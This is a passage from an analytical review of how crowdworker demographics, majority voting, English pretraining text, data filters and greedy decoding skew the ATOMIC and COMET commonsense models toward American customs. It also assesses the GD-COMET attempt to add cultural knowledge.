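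Researchers pick examples that their readers will understand at once, and many of these readers are American. The examples therefore show that the collections contain American knowledge, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

### Why the accuracy checks missed the bias

Both teams tested their collections and reported high accuracy. Sap and colleagues showed the workers' answers for 100 events to five other workers, who judged 86.2% of the answers valid. The figure ranged from 78% for descriptions of PersonX to 95% for PersonX's feelings. Hwang and colleagues had three workers judge each of 3,000 triples from ATOMIC-2020. The majority accepted 91.3%, rejected 6.5% and gave no judgment on 2.2%. The 84.5% acceptance rate for the BART version of COMET came from the same procedure, applied to 5,000 outputs.

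The judges came from Mechanical Turk, like the people who had written most of the answers. An American who reads that calling the police requires dialling 911 will accept it as correct. Hwang and colleagues screened the judges with a paid test of six triples. Workers qualified if they answered all six acceptably, or if they answered five acceptably and gave a good written reason for their other answer. The paper doesn't give the countries of the 173 judges who qualified. Like the vetting for Social Chemistry, the test may have favoured people who shared the researchers' idea of a sensible answer.

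The events in the tests came from the same sources as those in the training data. Sap and colleagues set aside 10% of their events for testing and put events that began with the same two content words in the same set, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorizing near-duplicates. Hwang and colleagues likewise made sure no head appeared in both the training and the test data. With these precautions, the tests measured whether a model could handle a new event of a familiar kind. A model could pass without any knowledge of Indian weddings if none of the test events concerned one. The automatic scores had the same limitation, because they measured how closely a model's wording matched the answers ATOMIC's workers had written.

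Accuracy also depends only on what a collection contains. A false triple lowers the score, but a missing custom doesn't.

The rating scale made local answers still harder to detect. Judges chose between "always/often", "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never" and "invalid", and either of the top two counted as acceptance. Most accepted triples about social behaviour received "sometimes/likely". Even a judge in Delhi could fairly give that rating to "dial 911", since it is true somewhere. The 91.3% is therefore the share of triples the judges found plausible, a weaker standard than being true for most people.

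Judges could opt out if a concept was too unfamiliar, and this option might have exposed cultural gaps. Hwang and colleagues examined the triples left without a judgment in the four collections they compared. Some used technical terms, such as the name of a bacterium, and others referred to what the researchers call highly specific entities, such as "singh", one of the most common surnames in India. The triple was nonsense ("singh" is capable of "bring key"), so the judges were right not to accept it, but the label shows that people can easily mistake something familiar to millions for an obscure detail.

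There is also some evidence that judges reject statements that are true but unusual. Hwang and colleagues asked workers for creative uses of objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Judges accepted 82.3% of ATOMIC-2020's triples about uses, compared with 96.3% of ConceptNet's more conventional ones. Hwang and colleagues think the creative uses probably explain the gap, because judges were rating how likely each use was and found some farfetched. Judges might treat unfamiliar customs the same way, though nobody tested that.

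### How a majority vote treats minority answers

A vote among three judges strengthens whichever group is larger. Let p be the share of workers who would accept an answer, and suppose that the three judges are a random draw from a large pool and decide independently. The probability that all three accept is p³. The probability that exactly two accept is 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the one who doesn't. The answer passes in either case, so its chance of passing is

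p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If 16% of judges are Indian and 75% are American, as in the raw survey data for the platform, an answer that only Indian judges accept passes about 7% of the time, and one that only American judges accept passes about 84% of the time. The American answer is twelve times as likely to pass, even though American judges outnumber Indian ones by less than five to one. With an Indian share of 12%, which is closer to the corrected estimate, the Indian answer's chance falls to 4%, and if all the judges lived in the United States, it would be zero.

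Real judges were not so strict. If a third of the Americans chose "sometimes/likely" for the Indian answer, p would rise from 0.16 to 0.41 and the chance of passing from 7% to 37%. Other judges might opt out, which the formula counts as not accepting. The 173 judges were also a small, screened group whose mix of nationalities may have differed from the platform's.

A vote like this can miss a fair amount of local content. Suppose one triple in 20 were acceptable only to Americans and everyone accepted the rest. Judges from the platform would give the collection a score of about 99%, while judges in India would give it 95%. Real scores are near 90%, so a difference of that size would be hard to tell from ordinary errors without comparing judges from different countries.

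In ATOMIC-2020 this vote only measured the accuracy of a sample, but a similar one helped decide which events entered ATOMIC. When a phrase mentioned more than one person, three workers chose the plausible readings, for example whether PersonX breaks PersonX's own arm or PersonY's. Sap and colleagues kept the readings that at least two workers chose. At the same stage of Event2Mind, workers' choices removed 8,406 of 17,806 candidates. Most were probably nonsense, but a reading that makes sense mainly in one culture could also be removed. To take an invented example, workers who have never come across an arranged marriage might find "PersonX chooses PersonY's husband" odd.

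The platform lets researchers restrict a task to workers in one country, as Acharya and colleagues did for their survey. Sap and colleagues could therefore have had Americans and Indians separately check the answers for the same 100 events. A large gap between the two groups' scores would have suggested that some answers hold in only one country.

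## What English web text adds

COMET was built on a language model that had already been trained on a large body of English text before it was trained on triples. The roughly 710,000 ATOMIC triples used for the first COMET contain perhaps 7 million words, while GPT, its underlying model, was trained on about a billion. If a user asks COMET about a food or festival that no crowdworker mentioned, most of what the model associates with the name must come from that earlier text.

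### The text behind GPT, GPT-2 and BART

OpenAI trained GPT, the base of the first COMET, on BookCorpus, which *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes as 7,185 self-published novels. It trained GPT-2, which Hwang and colleagues used in one version of COMET, on web pages linked from posts with at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. Facebook trained BART on the same text as its earlier model RoBERTa. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the sources of that text as BookCorpus, English Wikipedia, news articles, a collection of stories and an open copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages.

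None of these collections lists its authors' countries, but spelling is a clue. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares how often the American and British forms in 1,813 matched pairs appear in six collections of training text.

| Collection | Kind of text | American spelling | American vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | novels | 87% | 75% |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 73% | 61% |
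| C4 | web pages | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb | web pages | 77% | 68% |
| RedPajama (sample) | mixed | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma (sample) | mixed | 77% | 68% |

BookCorpus, the only text behind the original COMET, is the most American of the six. Writers in Britain, India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand mostly follow British conventions, so together they probably wrote only a small part of it. But these figures measure spelling, not nationality. A Filipino novelist would normally use American spelling, and an Indian one might adopt it to sell to American readers. The vocabulary counts are probably rougher, because a word like "flat" doesn't always mean a place to live.

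OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so Gururangan and colleagues examined the open copy of it. One percent of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its pages. The ten largest sources are nearly all American, British or Canadian news sites, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*. Three British outlets in that list contribute 289,000 pages and five American outlets contribute 367,000, so "Anglo-American" describes this part of the text better than "American".

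Gururangan and colleagues conclude from earlier research that an Anglo-American perspective dominates English Wikipedia, even though it accepts edits from anywhere. Seven of the ten people it mentions most are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity and one is Queen Victoria.

### Which countries web pages come from

Later models rely more heavily on general web pages. Filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of GPT-3's training data. C4, the best-documented collection of such text, contains 365 million pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. COMET's base models did not use C4, but it gives an idea of what English web text contains.

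Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, or about 27 pages, though all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

Those 27 pages can't be all that Nigerians wrote, because many sites rent space in foreign data centres. A Lagos newspaper hosted on a server in Virginia counts as American. Some services also keep copies of a site around the world and deliver the nearest one, so the result can depend on the researcher's location. Since the United States has so many data centres, the method probably overstates its share. Even a correct location for the author would not establish whose customs the page describes.

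Clues to a web page's country can disagree badly. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, using only clues in the web address, such as a ".uk" ending. They then compared samples of these labels with the server's location and the country declared in the page's code. Even among the labels with the strongest support, only 21.9% matched the server's country and 41.4% matched the declared one.

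The method assigned a country to only 25.6% of pages in the whole collection, and the published totals imply about 19% for the English part. British English formed the largest group, with 1.33 billion pages, ahead of American English, probably because British sites often end in ".uk" while most American ones end in ".com", which identifies no country. Web addresses therefore favour Britain, just as server locations favour the United States, for reasons that have little to do with who wrote the text.

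Two 2026 studies counted the countries that image captions refer to. One of them, *Where Do Images Come From?*, examined English captions that mention common things such as houses, roads and flags. The United States, Britain and Canada were overrepresented, and African and South American countries were underrepresented. Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions, so the language of a collection affects which countries its captions refer to.

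*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States had the largest share of captions with an identifiable country in four collections, ranging from 13.6% to 21.2%. The highest share was in RedCaps, which consists of Reddit posts. In a fifth collection, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States, a result the paper tentatively attributes to repeated content. The U.S. shares are far below the 51.3% for C4's servers, partly because a caption can name any country and partly because Americans don't usually name their own country when captioning local photos.

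No published figure gives the share of English training text that Americans wrote. Precise percentages for "American text" are based on server locations, spellings or place names. Americans very likely wrote more of the text than people from any other country, and foreign hosting alone does not easily explain the gap between 90,000 pages and 27.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. For C4, Google researchers began with 1.1 billion pages in English and kept a third. One of their filters dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. It removed 30 million of the 395 million pages that had passed the other filters. Those pages held about a fifth of the text, presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject and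 found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

The word-list filter also removed some dialects much more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates which American dialect a text resembles, and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. Of the pages that remained, 97.8% were white-aligned. A mostly American collection can therefore leave out many Americans. The program was trained on American tweets, so its results don't show how the filter affected Indian or Nigerian English.

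Another rule kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Its effect on pages about other cultures is unknown, but an English recipe full of Hindi or Swahili words seems more likely to be removed than one without them.

"Quality" filters make a subtler selection. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to tell trusted text from random web pages, then favoured pages that resembled the trusted text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter, using books, Wikipedia and a copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2 as the trusted examples. They used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas received higher scores on average. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised scores by one percentage point. Together,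 the factors accounted for 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject affected its score more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food and restaurants, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Pieces about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored lowest, almost 6 points below food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by another 5 points. The filter therefore ranked first-person writing about meals and holidays below political commentary. This bears directly on commonsense because people describe their customs in such writing.

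A test on 12,100 essays by learners of English gave a similar result. An essay's assigned topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

All the school newspapers in the study were American, so it can't show that the filter prefers American writing to Kenyan writing. GPT-3's filter also played no part in GPT, GPT-2 or BART. But Gururangan and colleagues built their version of it partly from the kind of pages that Reddit users had chosen for GPT-2, so an early selection by one website's users can influence what later models learn.

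### What insiders leave out

Even unfiltered text would misrepresent everyday life because of reporting bias. Sap and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by having workers write ATOMIC's answers, but pretraining brings some of it back in COMET.

The bias also affects who describes customs. A Kenyan writing for other Kenyans has no reason to explain that people eat ugali with their hands, but a visitor from Ohio might. English descriptions of a custom may therefore come largely from outsiders, who notice whatever differs from home and sometimes misunderstand it.

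Americans also leave out the obvious, but there is so much American text that passing mentions of it accumulate. In thousands of novels a character leaves a tip, and the author almost never explains that this is an American custom. A travel writer describing how people in Japan take off their shoes, by contrast, will probably name the country in the same sentence. A model trained on such text would learn to associate foreign habits with a country but not American ones, so it would give the American habit in answer to any question that doesn't name a country.

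Some GPT-2 results fit this account. Hwang and colleagues tested its largest version, GPT2-XL, without training it on triples. Judges accepted 50.3% of its answers on ConceptNet, which includes many facts that people do write down, such as a mango being a fruit. They accepted only 36.6% on ATOMIC-2020, and 1.3% on questions about what might prevent an event, such as a cat allergy preventing an adoption. Reporting bias may not be the whole explanation, because GPT2-XL also had to infer from a short phrase what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

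The FineWeb labels provide some evidence about pages written by outsiders. Pages linked to Middle Africa include 20.5 million in English and 1.6 million in the region's own main languages, though English is a main language in only a small part of the region. Outsiders may have written many of the English pages, but local people seeking foreign readers may have done so too. The labels are also unreliable. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that in 34% of the language-and-region groups they studied, a single website supplied more than half of the pages.

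People do sometimes write down what is obvious within their own culture. Recipes list every step, and wedding guides give the number of guests to expect. India and Nigeria also have large English-language presses whose readers are mostly local. Reporting bias should therefore distort coverage of customs most when the people who practice them seldom write in English, and least when they have a large English readership at home.

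### How frequency decides what a phrase means

A phrase can mean different things in different places, and a language model receives no label that separates the meanings. It learns to predict which words follow the phrase across all its uses. If s stands for one possible meaning, the best possible prediction is a weighted average:

P(next word | phrase) = Σₛ P(s | phrase) × P(next word | phrase, s)

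The weight P(s | phrase) is the share of the phrase's uses in the training text that have meaning s. Suppose "football" means the American game in 90% of its uses and soccer in 10%. After "PersonX plays football", a well-trained model would give about nine times as much weight to the American game, and its greedy output would mention a touchdown, even though far more people worldwide play soccer.

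Context can reverse the default reading of "football" as the American game. If the name "Lagos" is 50 times as likely to appear in a sentence about soccer as in one about American football, adding it changes the odds of soccer from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. The training text must contain enough sentences about football in Lagos for a model to learn this association, and most ATOMIC events include no such clue.

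Rare phrases are harder for a model to interpret when their words are common on their own. If a phrase hardly ever appears in the training text, the model has to rely mostly on the individual words. This is a likely reason why COMET treats a "dutch baby", a kind of pancake, as an infant.

The best evidence that frequency affects cultural knowledge comes from OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is open to search. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, then worked out which items the model had linked to a culture through its training text:

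1. For each item and culture, they found the training documents in which the two appear close together and other cultures don't dominate.
2. They divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item.
3. If one culture's result stood far above those of the other cultures for which the model had produced the item, they counted the item as "memorized" for that culture.

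Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Ninety-seven of the 110 cultures had at least one memorized food, but only 45 had a memorized garment. On average, memorized items made up only 4% of the food answers and under 1% of the clothing answers, although the figure for Mexican food was 42%.

The model produced generic items, such as chicken, jeans and T-shirts, for more than half of all cultures. These items made up 79% of its food answers and 91% of its clothing answers. Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the memorized ones. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, such as a kimono to a South Korean neighbour.

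Generic answers are often true, since people in most countries eat chicken and wear jeans. The correlations may also be inflated, because a culture that appears in more documents will appear near more foods by chance, which makes it easier for a food to count as memorized. The method can also misjudge shared dishes. It classified biryani as an Indian dish that the model had carried over to Pakistan, where people have eaten it for centuries. Li and colleagues studied one model and didn't test phrases with several meanings, so their results support the explanation of the "dutch baby" error only indirectly.

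In their results, the memorized items included business suits for Japan and Western-style bridal gowns for India. A tourist would be unlikely to remark on either, so the English training text must describe some ordinary local life as well as what outsiders notice about other cultures.

### What fine-tuning on triples can and can't add

Hwang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model an "interface" to what it already holds. They base this partly on tests with heads that don't appear in the training triples. If COMET answered correctly about an object it had never seen in a triple, its knowledge of that object had to come from pretraining, and it could have learned from the triples only what sort of answer each relation calls for.

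This training raised GPT2-XL's acceptance on ATOMIC-2020 from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger, reached 73.0% with no fine-tuning and only a few examples in its prompt. A few examples can't teach much about the world, so GPT-3 must have had most of that knowledge already.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a pure interface. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on TransOMCS, a collection of triples that a program had extracted from web sentences. Judges accepted only 41.7% of those triples. Acceptance on the collection's own test questions fell from 28.7% before training to 26.9% after. The content of the triples evidently matters, at least when much of it is wrong, though the poor quality of the test questions may also have kept the scores down. Hwang and colleagues left separating knowledge from its expression to future work.

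If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to express what it learned in pretraining, gaps in English text will survive fine-tuning on ATOMIC. Suppose a model has hardly ever encountered the word "ugali". Training on triples can teach it to answer an xNeed query with a preparatory step, but not what cooking ugali involves, unless some triple includes that information. More triples about spaghetti would make its answers about ugali more fluent but no more informative. Triples about ugali could fill that gap.

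Fine-tuning could also hide knowledge that a model already has. A large web corpus surely contains accounts of Indian weddings that last several days. But if most of the workers who described weddings were Americans, their triples would train COMET to give American answers whenever the head names no country, and the Indian accounts would go unused. The model would then need a way to draw on what it already has, rather than new knowledge. One way to tell whether knowledge is hidden or missing is to change the triples while holding the language model fixed, and then do the reverse, as researchers have done for stereotyped statements about nations and religions.

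## What COMET infers about culture-specific concepts

A Dutch baby is a large, puffy oven pancake. In *GD-COMET*, Mehar Bhatia and Vered Shwartz gave COMET the event "PersonX eats a dutch baby". COMET predicted that PersonX would want to throw up, drink water or wash the baby, and that other people would feel sad or angry and see PersonX as greedy, disgusting and mean.

COMET also described PersonX as hungry, which makes more sense for someone eating a meal. The model seems to have mixed words about food, associated with the verb "eats", with words about infants, associated with the noun "baby".

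Bhatia and Shwartz present COMET's confusion of a Dutch baby with an infant as a sign of its North American perspective, but the dish is itself American. Food writers usually trace it to a restaurant in early twentieth-century Seattle, the city where ATOMIC's creators worked. A rare phrase made of common words could mislead the model wherever the dish came from. The model is unlikely to make this kind of mistake with a single unfamiliar word such as "ugali."

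### Wrong senses, generic answers and imported customs

In the pancake example, COMET interpreted the words in the wrong sense. It can also give an answer so general that it would fit almost anything, or one based on a custom from the wrong country.

Bhatia and Shwartz tested COMET on scenes from films and television, including a South Korean scene in which somebody bows to apologize. They describe COMET's inferences about this scene as "generic and irrelevant", and a question-answering program that used them chose the wrong answer. The same program answered correctly when it used inferences from GD-COMET, their modified version of the model. People in South Korea also bow to greet each other, so a model has to consider the situation as well as the custom to avoid treating every bow as an apology.

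Generic answers are easy to overlook because most of them are true. For the Dutch baby, a kind of pancake, GD-COMET makes five predictions of what PersonX wants: a full stomach, a full belly, to satisfy hunger, to be full and to have a snack. These are sensible and correct the misreading of the phrase as an infant, but they would fit a sandwich equally well and show no knowledge of the pancake.

Clear published examples of an imported custom are harder to find. The closest in the original COMET paper is the event "X eats red meat", for which COMET predicted the effect "gets fat", and Bosselut and colleagues mark this prediction as plausible. That effect would readily occur to someone in a country where meat is cheap and dieting is common, but in a Hindu family that avoids beef, a more obvious effect might be an argument with relatives. ATOMIC itself contains a clearer example, "dial 911".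 Training rewards COMET for reproducing this phrase, regardless of which country the user has in mind.

An imported custom is probably the most misleading of these errors. Users can see that "wash the baby" is wrong, and a generic answer does little harm. But "dial 911" is fluent, specific and correct for some people, so only users who already know the local emergency number would notice the error.

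### Why a mixed group of workers can produce one-sided answers

Some of the workers who wrote ATOMIC's answers probably lived outside North America, but their customs can still be missing from COMET's output. Suppose that several groups of workers answer questions about the same event. The model fits their answers best if it learns a weighted average of what the groups write, much as it averages over the meanings of "football":

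P(tail | h, r) = Σ_g w_g × P_g(tail | h, r)

Here h is the event, r is the relation, w_g is the share of answers from group g, and P_g is the probability that someone in that group writes a given tail.

For the event "PersonX attends a wedding", what PersonX needs to do first depends on how long weddings last. They lasted a few hours for the Americans whom Acharya and colleagues surveyed and several days for the Indians. In this illustration, 75% of the answers come from the United States, 16% from India and 9% from elsewhere. These shares and the percentages for each answer are invented.

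| Group | Share of answers | "clear an afternoon" | "clear a day" | "clear several days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| India | 16% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Elsewhere | 9% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 61.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |

A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would accurately represent what the workers wrote. Greedy decoding makes the output one-sided. All three answers begin with "clear", and the most likely next word is "an", so the model outputs "clear an afternoon" every time. That answer made up 62% of the training data but makes up all of the output, and the Indian answer never appears.

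Recruiting more Indian workers would leave the output unchanged until they supplied about 44% of the answers, assuming the other two groups shrank in proportion. The output would then switch to "clear several days" for everyone, including Americans.

The largest group's answer doesn't always rank first, because a decoder compares strings of words rather than their meanings. If the Americans divided their answers equally among six phrases, each with a different second word, none would have much more than 12.5% of the probability, and "clear several days" could rank first with 17.1%. The majority's advantage is greatest when its members share a stock phrase, such as "dial 911".

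A developer could sample instead, choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability. The Indian answer would then appear about once in every six attempts. Bosselut and colleagues tested sampling from only the five or ten most likely words at each step. Judges accepted 53.3% of the tails with five words and 43.6% with ten, compared with 77.5% for greedy decoding. Sampling produces mistakes as well as minority customs, and the figures don't measure how many of the rejected tails were true somewhere else. But a developer who wants the highest score has a reason to choose greedy decoding, which hides minority answers.

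Beam search is a compromise that returns several candidates. With five candidates, "clear several days" would have a good chance of appearing. But rewordings of one idea can take up those places, as "a full stomach", "a full belly" and "to be full" did for the Dutch baby. A user who received both wedding answers would still not know which country each one fits.

Naming the country in the event should help. For "PersonX attends a wedding in India", an ideal model would use only the Indian row, and "clear several days" would rise to 90%. But ATOMIC doesn't record where its workers lived, so a model can't learn from its triples which answers apply to India. COMET would have to learn that link mainly from its pretraining text.

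The real process is more complicated than the example. At most three workers answered each question in ATOMIC, so the model averages over many similar events, and pretraining has already shaped its predictions. The example shows how mixed data can produce one-sided output, but not how often this happens.

### Giving COMET more cultural text

If COMET lacks cultural knowledge because its pretraining text contained too little, more text should help even if the triples stay the same. Bhatia and Shwartz tested roughly this. They chose not to collect a new ATOMIC from workers around the world, which would have been expensive, and changed the language model underneath instead:

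1. They took BART, the base of the most recent COMET, and selected 770,000 English statements about particular cultures from CANDLE, a collection that a program had extracted from web pages. They kept statements that scored as highly distinctive of a region.
2. They trained BART on these statements with its original pretraining exercises. The model receives a damaged text, with words hidden or deleted or sentences out of order, and has to restore it.
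3. They then trained the result on ATOMIC-2020 with the same settings that Hwang and colleagues had used for COMET.

The idea relies on Bosselut and colleagues' finding that knowledge from pretraining carries over into COMET's answers. Training on ATOMIC-2020 comes last, so it could pull the answers back towards American habits. Bhatia and Shwartz don't report training on the two kinds of data in another order or together.

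Bhatia and Shwartz quote a CANDLE statement that describes the Dutch baby as a German pancake made in the oven. The text added to GD-COMET's training may therefore have included a definition of the dish. The example shows that GD-COMET can retain such knowledge after training on triples, but it doesn't test how the model handles a concept missing from that text.

For a broader test, Bhatia and Shwartz wrote 20 sentences for each of India, South Korea, Nigeria, Iran and Indonesia by inserting local foods, drinks, garments and festivals into templates such as "PersonX wears [concept] in [country]". COMET and GD-COMET each produced five inferences per sentence for each of 34 relations, or 3,400 per country and model. The paper doesn't specify whether the judges rated all of them.

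The judges were ten graduate students, two from each country, who scored each inference from 0 to 3 on three criteria. Cultural relevance meant that the inference was accurate and reflected the culture's customs and values. Stereotype avoidance meant that it didn't repeat a stereotype about the culture. Linguistic accuracy covered grammar and whether the wording suited the culture. In the table, COMET's score comes before the arrow and GD-COMET's after it.

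| Country | Cultural relevance | Stereotype avoidance | Linguistic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.32 → 2.62 | 2.16 → 2.54 | 2.65 → 2.73 |
| South Korea | 1.93 → 2.13 | 1.86 → 1.92 | 2.32 → 2.35 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 → 2.25 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.27 → 2.35 |
| Iran | 2.09 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.38 | 2.42 → 2.58 |
| Indonesia | 2.28 → 2.43 | 2.36 → 2.46 | 2.55 → 2.58 |

Cultural relevance scores rose in all five countries, by 0.15 to 0.30 points. Bhatia and Shwartz write that GD-COMET "consistently outperforms" the standard model, and it did so in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was stereotype avoidance in Nigeria, where the score fell slightly. Most of the average gain in stereotype avoidance came from India. The average change in the other four countries was only 0.04 points, so the added text did little there to reduce stereotypes. Bhatia and Shwartz acknowledge that some of the web statements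 may contain stereotypes themselves.

The unmodified COMET did better than the Dutch baby example suggests, averaging 2.12 out of 3 for cultural relevance on sentences chosen for their local content. Generic answers may explain part of this, because the relevance criterion combines accuracy with cultural content. A judge might give a fairly good score to the inference that someone who eats a Nigerian dish will feel full.

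A combined score can hide a large difference between correctness and cultural specificity, which native speakers later judged separately for *LLMs as Cultural Archives*. Of the Arabic statements that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote about Egypt, they judged 82.8% correct but only 13.4% specific to Egypt.

The test didn't include a Western country, so it can't establish that COMET is biased towards the West. COMET might have scored 2.12 on sentences about Canada too. The scores also can't be used to rank the five countries, because each had its own two judges and one pair may have been stricter than another. Within each country, the two judges agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, averaged 0.66 for COMET and 0.70 for GD-COMET.

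A gain of 0.2 points from 20 sentences and two judges is modest evidence. Bhatia and Shwartz report no test of statistical significance and don't say whether the judges knew which model had written each inference. They also had no control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, which would have shown whether the cultural content made the difference. The concepts seem to have come from CANDLE's own categories, which would favour the model trained on CANDLE. Still, relevance rose in all five countries, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

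### A test on film scenes

The second test included Western material. *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions about 328 images, mostly from films and television series. Its name comes from an older set, VCR, whose images come mainly from Western films. People familiar with each region picked scenes with local features, such as weddings, funerals and festivals. Others wrote questions about them in English, such as why a person in the picture is so happy. Yin and colleagues kept a question and its answer only if at least two of three people from the region approved them.

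VisualBERT, the weaker of two models trained on VCR and tested on the new questions, answered 64.4% correctly for Western scenes, 54.9% for South Asian ones, 47.5% for African ones and 45.5% for East Asian ones. Guessing would give 25%. The gap between Western and other scenes was widest for subjects such as weddings, religion and festivals, where it ranged from 8 to 24 points. For parties, restaurants and students it was about one point or less.

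Part of the problem was inference rather than vision. Yin and colleagues added simple questions about what was visible, such as what someone is wearing. VisualBERT scored 9 points lower on African scenes than on Western ones for the simple questions, and 26 points lower for questions that needed inference. These figures are rough because there were only 16 to 26 simple questions per region. But they suggest that a program could recognize a red dress and a covered face without concluding that the woman is a bride, an inference that a commonsense model might supply.

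People did much better, even when they weren't locals. Workers in the United States and Britain correctly answered 91% of a sample of the Western questions, 93% of the South Asian ones, 88% of the African ones and 83% of the East Asian ones. Yin and colleagues had told the question writers to avoid names specific to one region, and outsiders could evidently work out most answers from the picture. GD-VCR therefore tests a program's ability to interpret unfamiliar scenes more than its detailed knowledge of local customs.

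Bhatia and Shwartz attached COMET to another program of this kind, VL-BERT. For each picture, they gave COMET the question, phrases from an automatic caption and the name of the country. COMET produced 170 inferences from this text, and the researchers selected those closest in meaning to the question. VL-BERT compressed these into one extra piece of input and scored the four possible answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with GD-COMET and averaged three training runs for each version.

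| Region | Questions | Without COMET | With COMET | With GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 275 | 65.27% | 66.78% | 69.93% |
| South Asia | 221 | 64.92% | 64.25% | 68.17% |
| Africa | 108 | 58.17% | 57.71% | 64.81% |
| East Asia | 282 | 47.88% | 49.64% | 53.07% |
| All | 886 | 58.63% | 59.59% | 63.51% |

COMET raised the overall score by about one point. It helped on Western and East Asian scenes and slightly hurt on South Asian and African ones. This pattern only partly fits an American bias, because East Asia had the largest gain. The losses are also tiny, at one or two questions out of 221 for South Asia and half a question out of 108 for Africa.

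Chance differences between training runs were much larger than the loss with COMET. On African scenes, the individual runs scored 54.8%, 62.0% and 59.7% without COMET, and 55.6%, 55.6% and 62.0% with it. Adding or removing one run could have turned the loss into a gain. The African images also come mainly from East Africa, so a larger set of them would still reveal little about the continent as a whole.

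GD-COMET's advantage is more reliable. Its lowest overall score in three runs was 62.6%, and COMET's highest was 59.8%. On average, it answered about 35 more of the 886 questions correctly than COMET. Its largest gain was 7 points, on African scenes, though that is only about eight questions.

GD-COMET made the program more accurate on scenes from nearly every region but did little to reduce the differences between regions. Scores rose by 3.2 points on Western scenes, 3.4 on East Asian scenes and 3.9 on South Asian scenes. The gap between Western and East Asian scenes was 17.1 points with COMET and 16.9 with GD-COMET. The Western gain complicates the explanation that GD-COMET did better because it had learned about cultures that COMET had missed, since Western scores should then have changed little.

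CANDLE's coverage could account for this, since its 386 cultures include Western ones. Yin and colleagues also picked Western scenes for their cultural content, so knowing Western customs would help with them. Further training on clean, factual sentences may instead have improved the model in a way that had little to do with culture. A control model trained on ordinary text would again have helped decide between these explanations.

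Both COMET and GD-COMET received the country name, so the name alone can't explain why one did better than the other, although GD-COMET may have made better use of it. The version without COMET received neither the country name nor the caption phrases, so comparing it with COMET mixes the effect of the inferences with the effect of this extra information. Including the name also makes the test unlike ordinary use of COMET, since most ATOMIC events don't mention a country. The scores therefore don't show what COMET infers without a country name.

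Bhatia and Shwartz also tried BART with the cultural training but without the triples. The overall score fell to 52.7%, six points below the program that used no inferences. The cultural statements were evidently of little use until the model had learned from ATOMIC-2020 to turn them into answers about causes, needs and feelings. This fits Hwang and colleagues' idea that triples teach a model to express what it has learned elsewhere. At least part of COMET's weakness on unfamiliar concepts was missing knowledge, because adding text improved the answers while the triples stayed the same.

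### Where COMET was used and whether it did harm

Other researchers have built COMET into programs for many purposes. Hwang and colleagues mention sarcastic comments, therapy chatbots and automatic story plots. Users of such a program see a reply or story that COMET's inferences have influenced, but not the inferences themselves, which makes an imported custom harder to trace.

Some of this work assumed that COMET's knowledge applies everywhere. *Profiling the news spreading barriers using news headlines* (2023) used COMET's inferences to study what keeps news from spreading. The paper acknowledges that common knowledge can vary by region and culture, but says commonsense knowledge is expected to be "roughly typical to all humans". That assumption is fair for some subjects but not for weddings or emergency numbers, which might well come up in a study of how news crosses borders.

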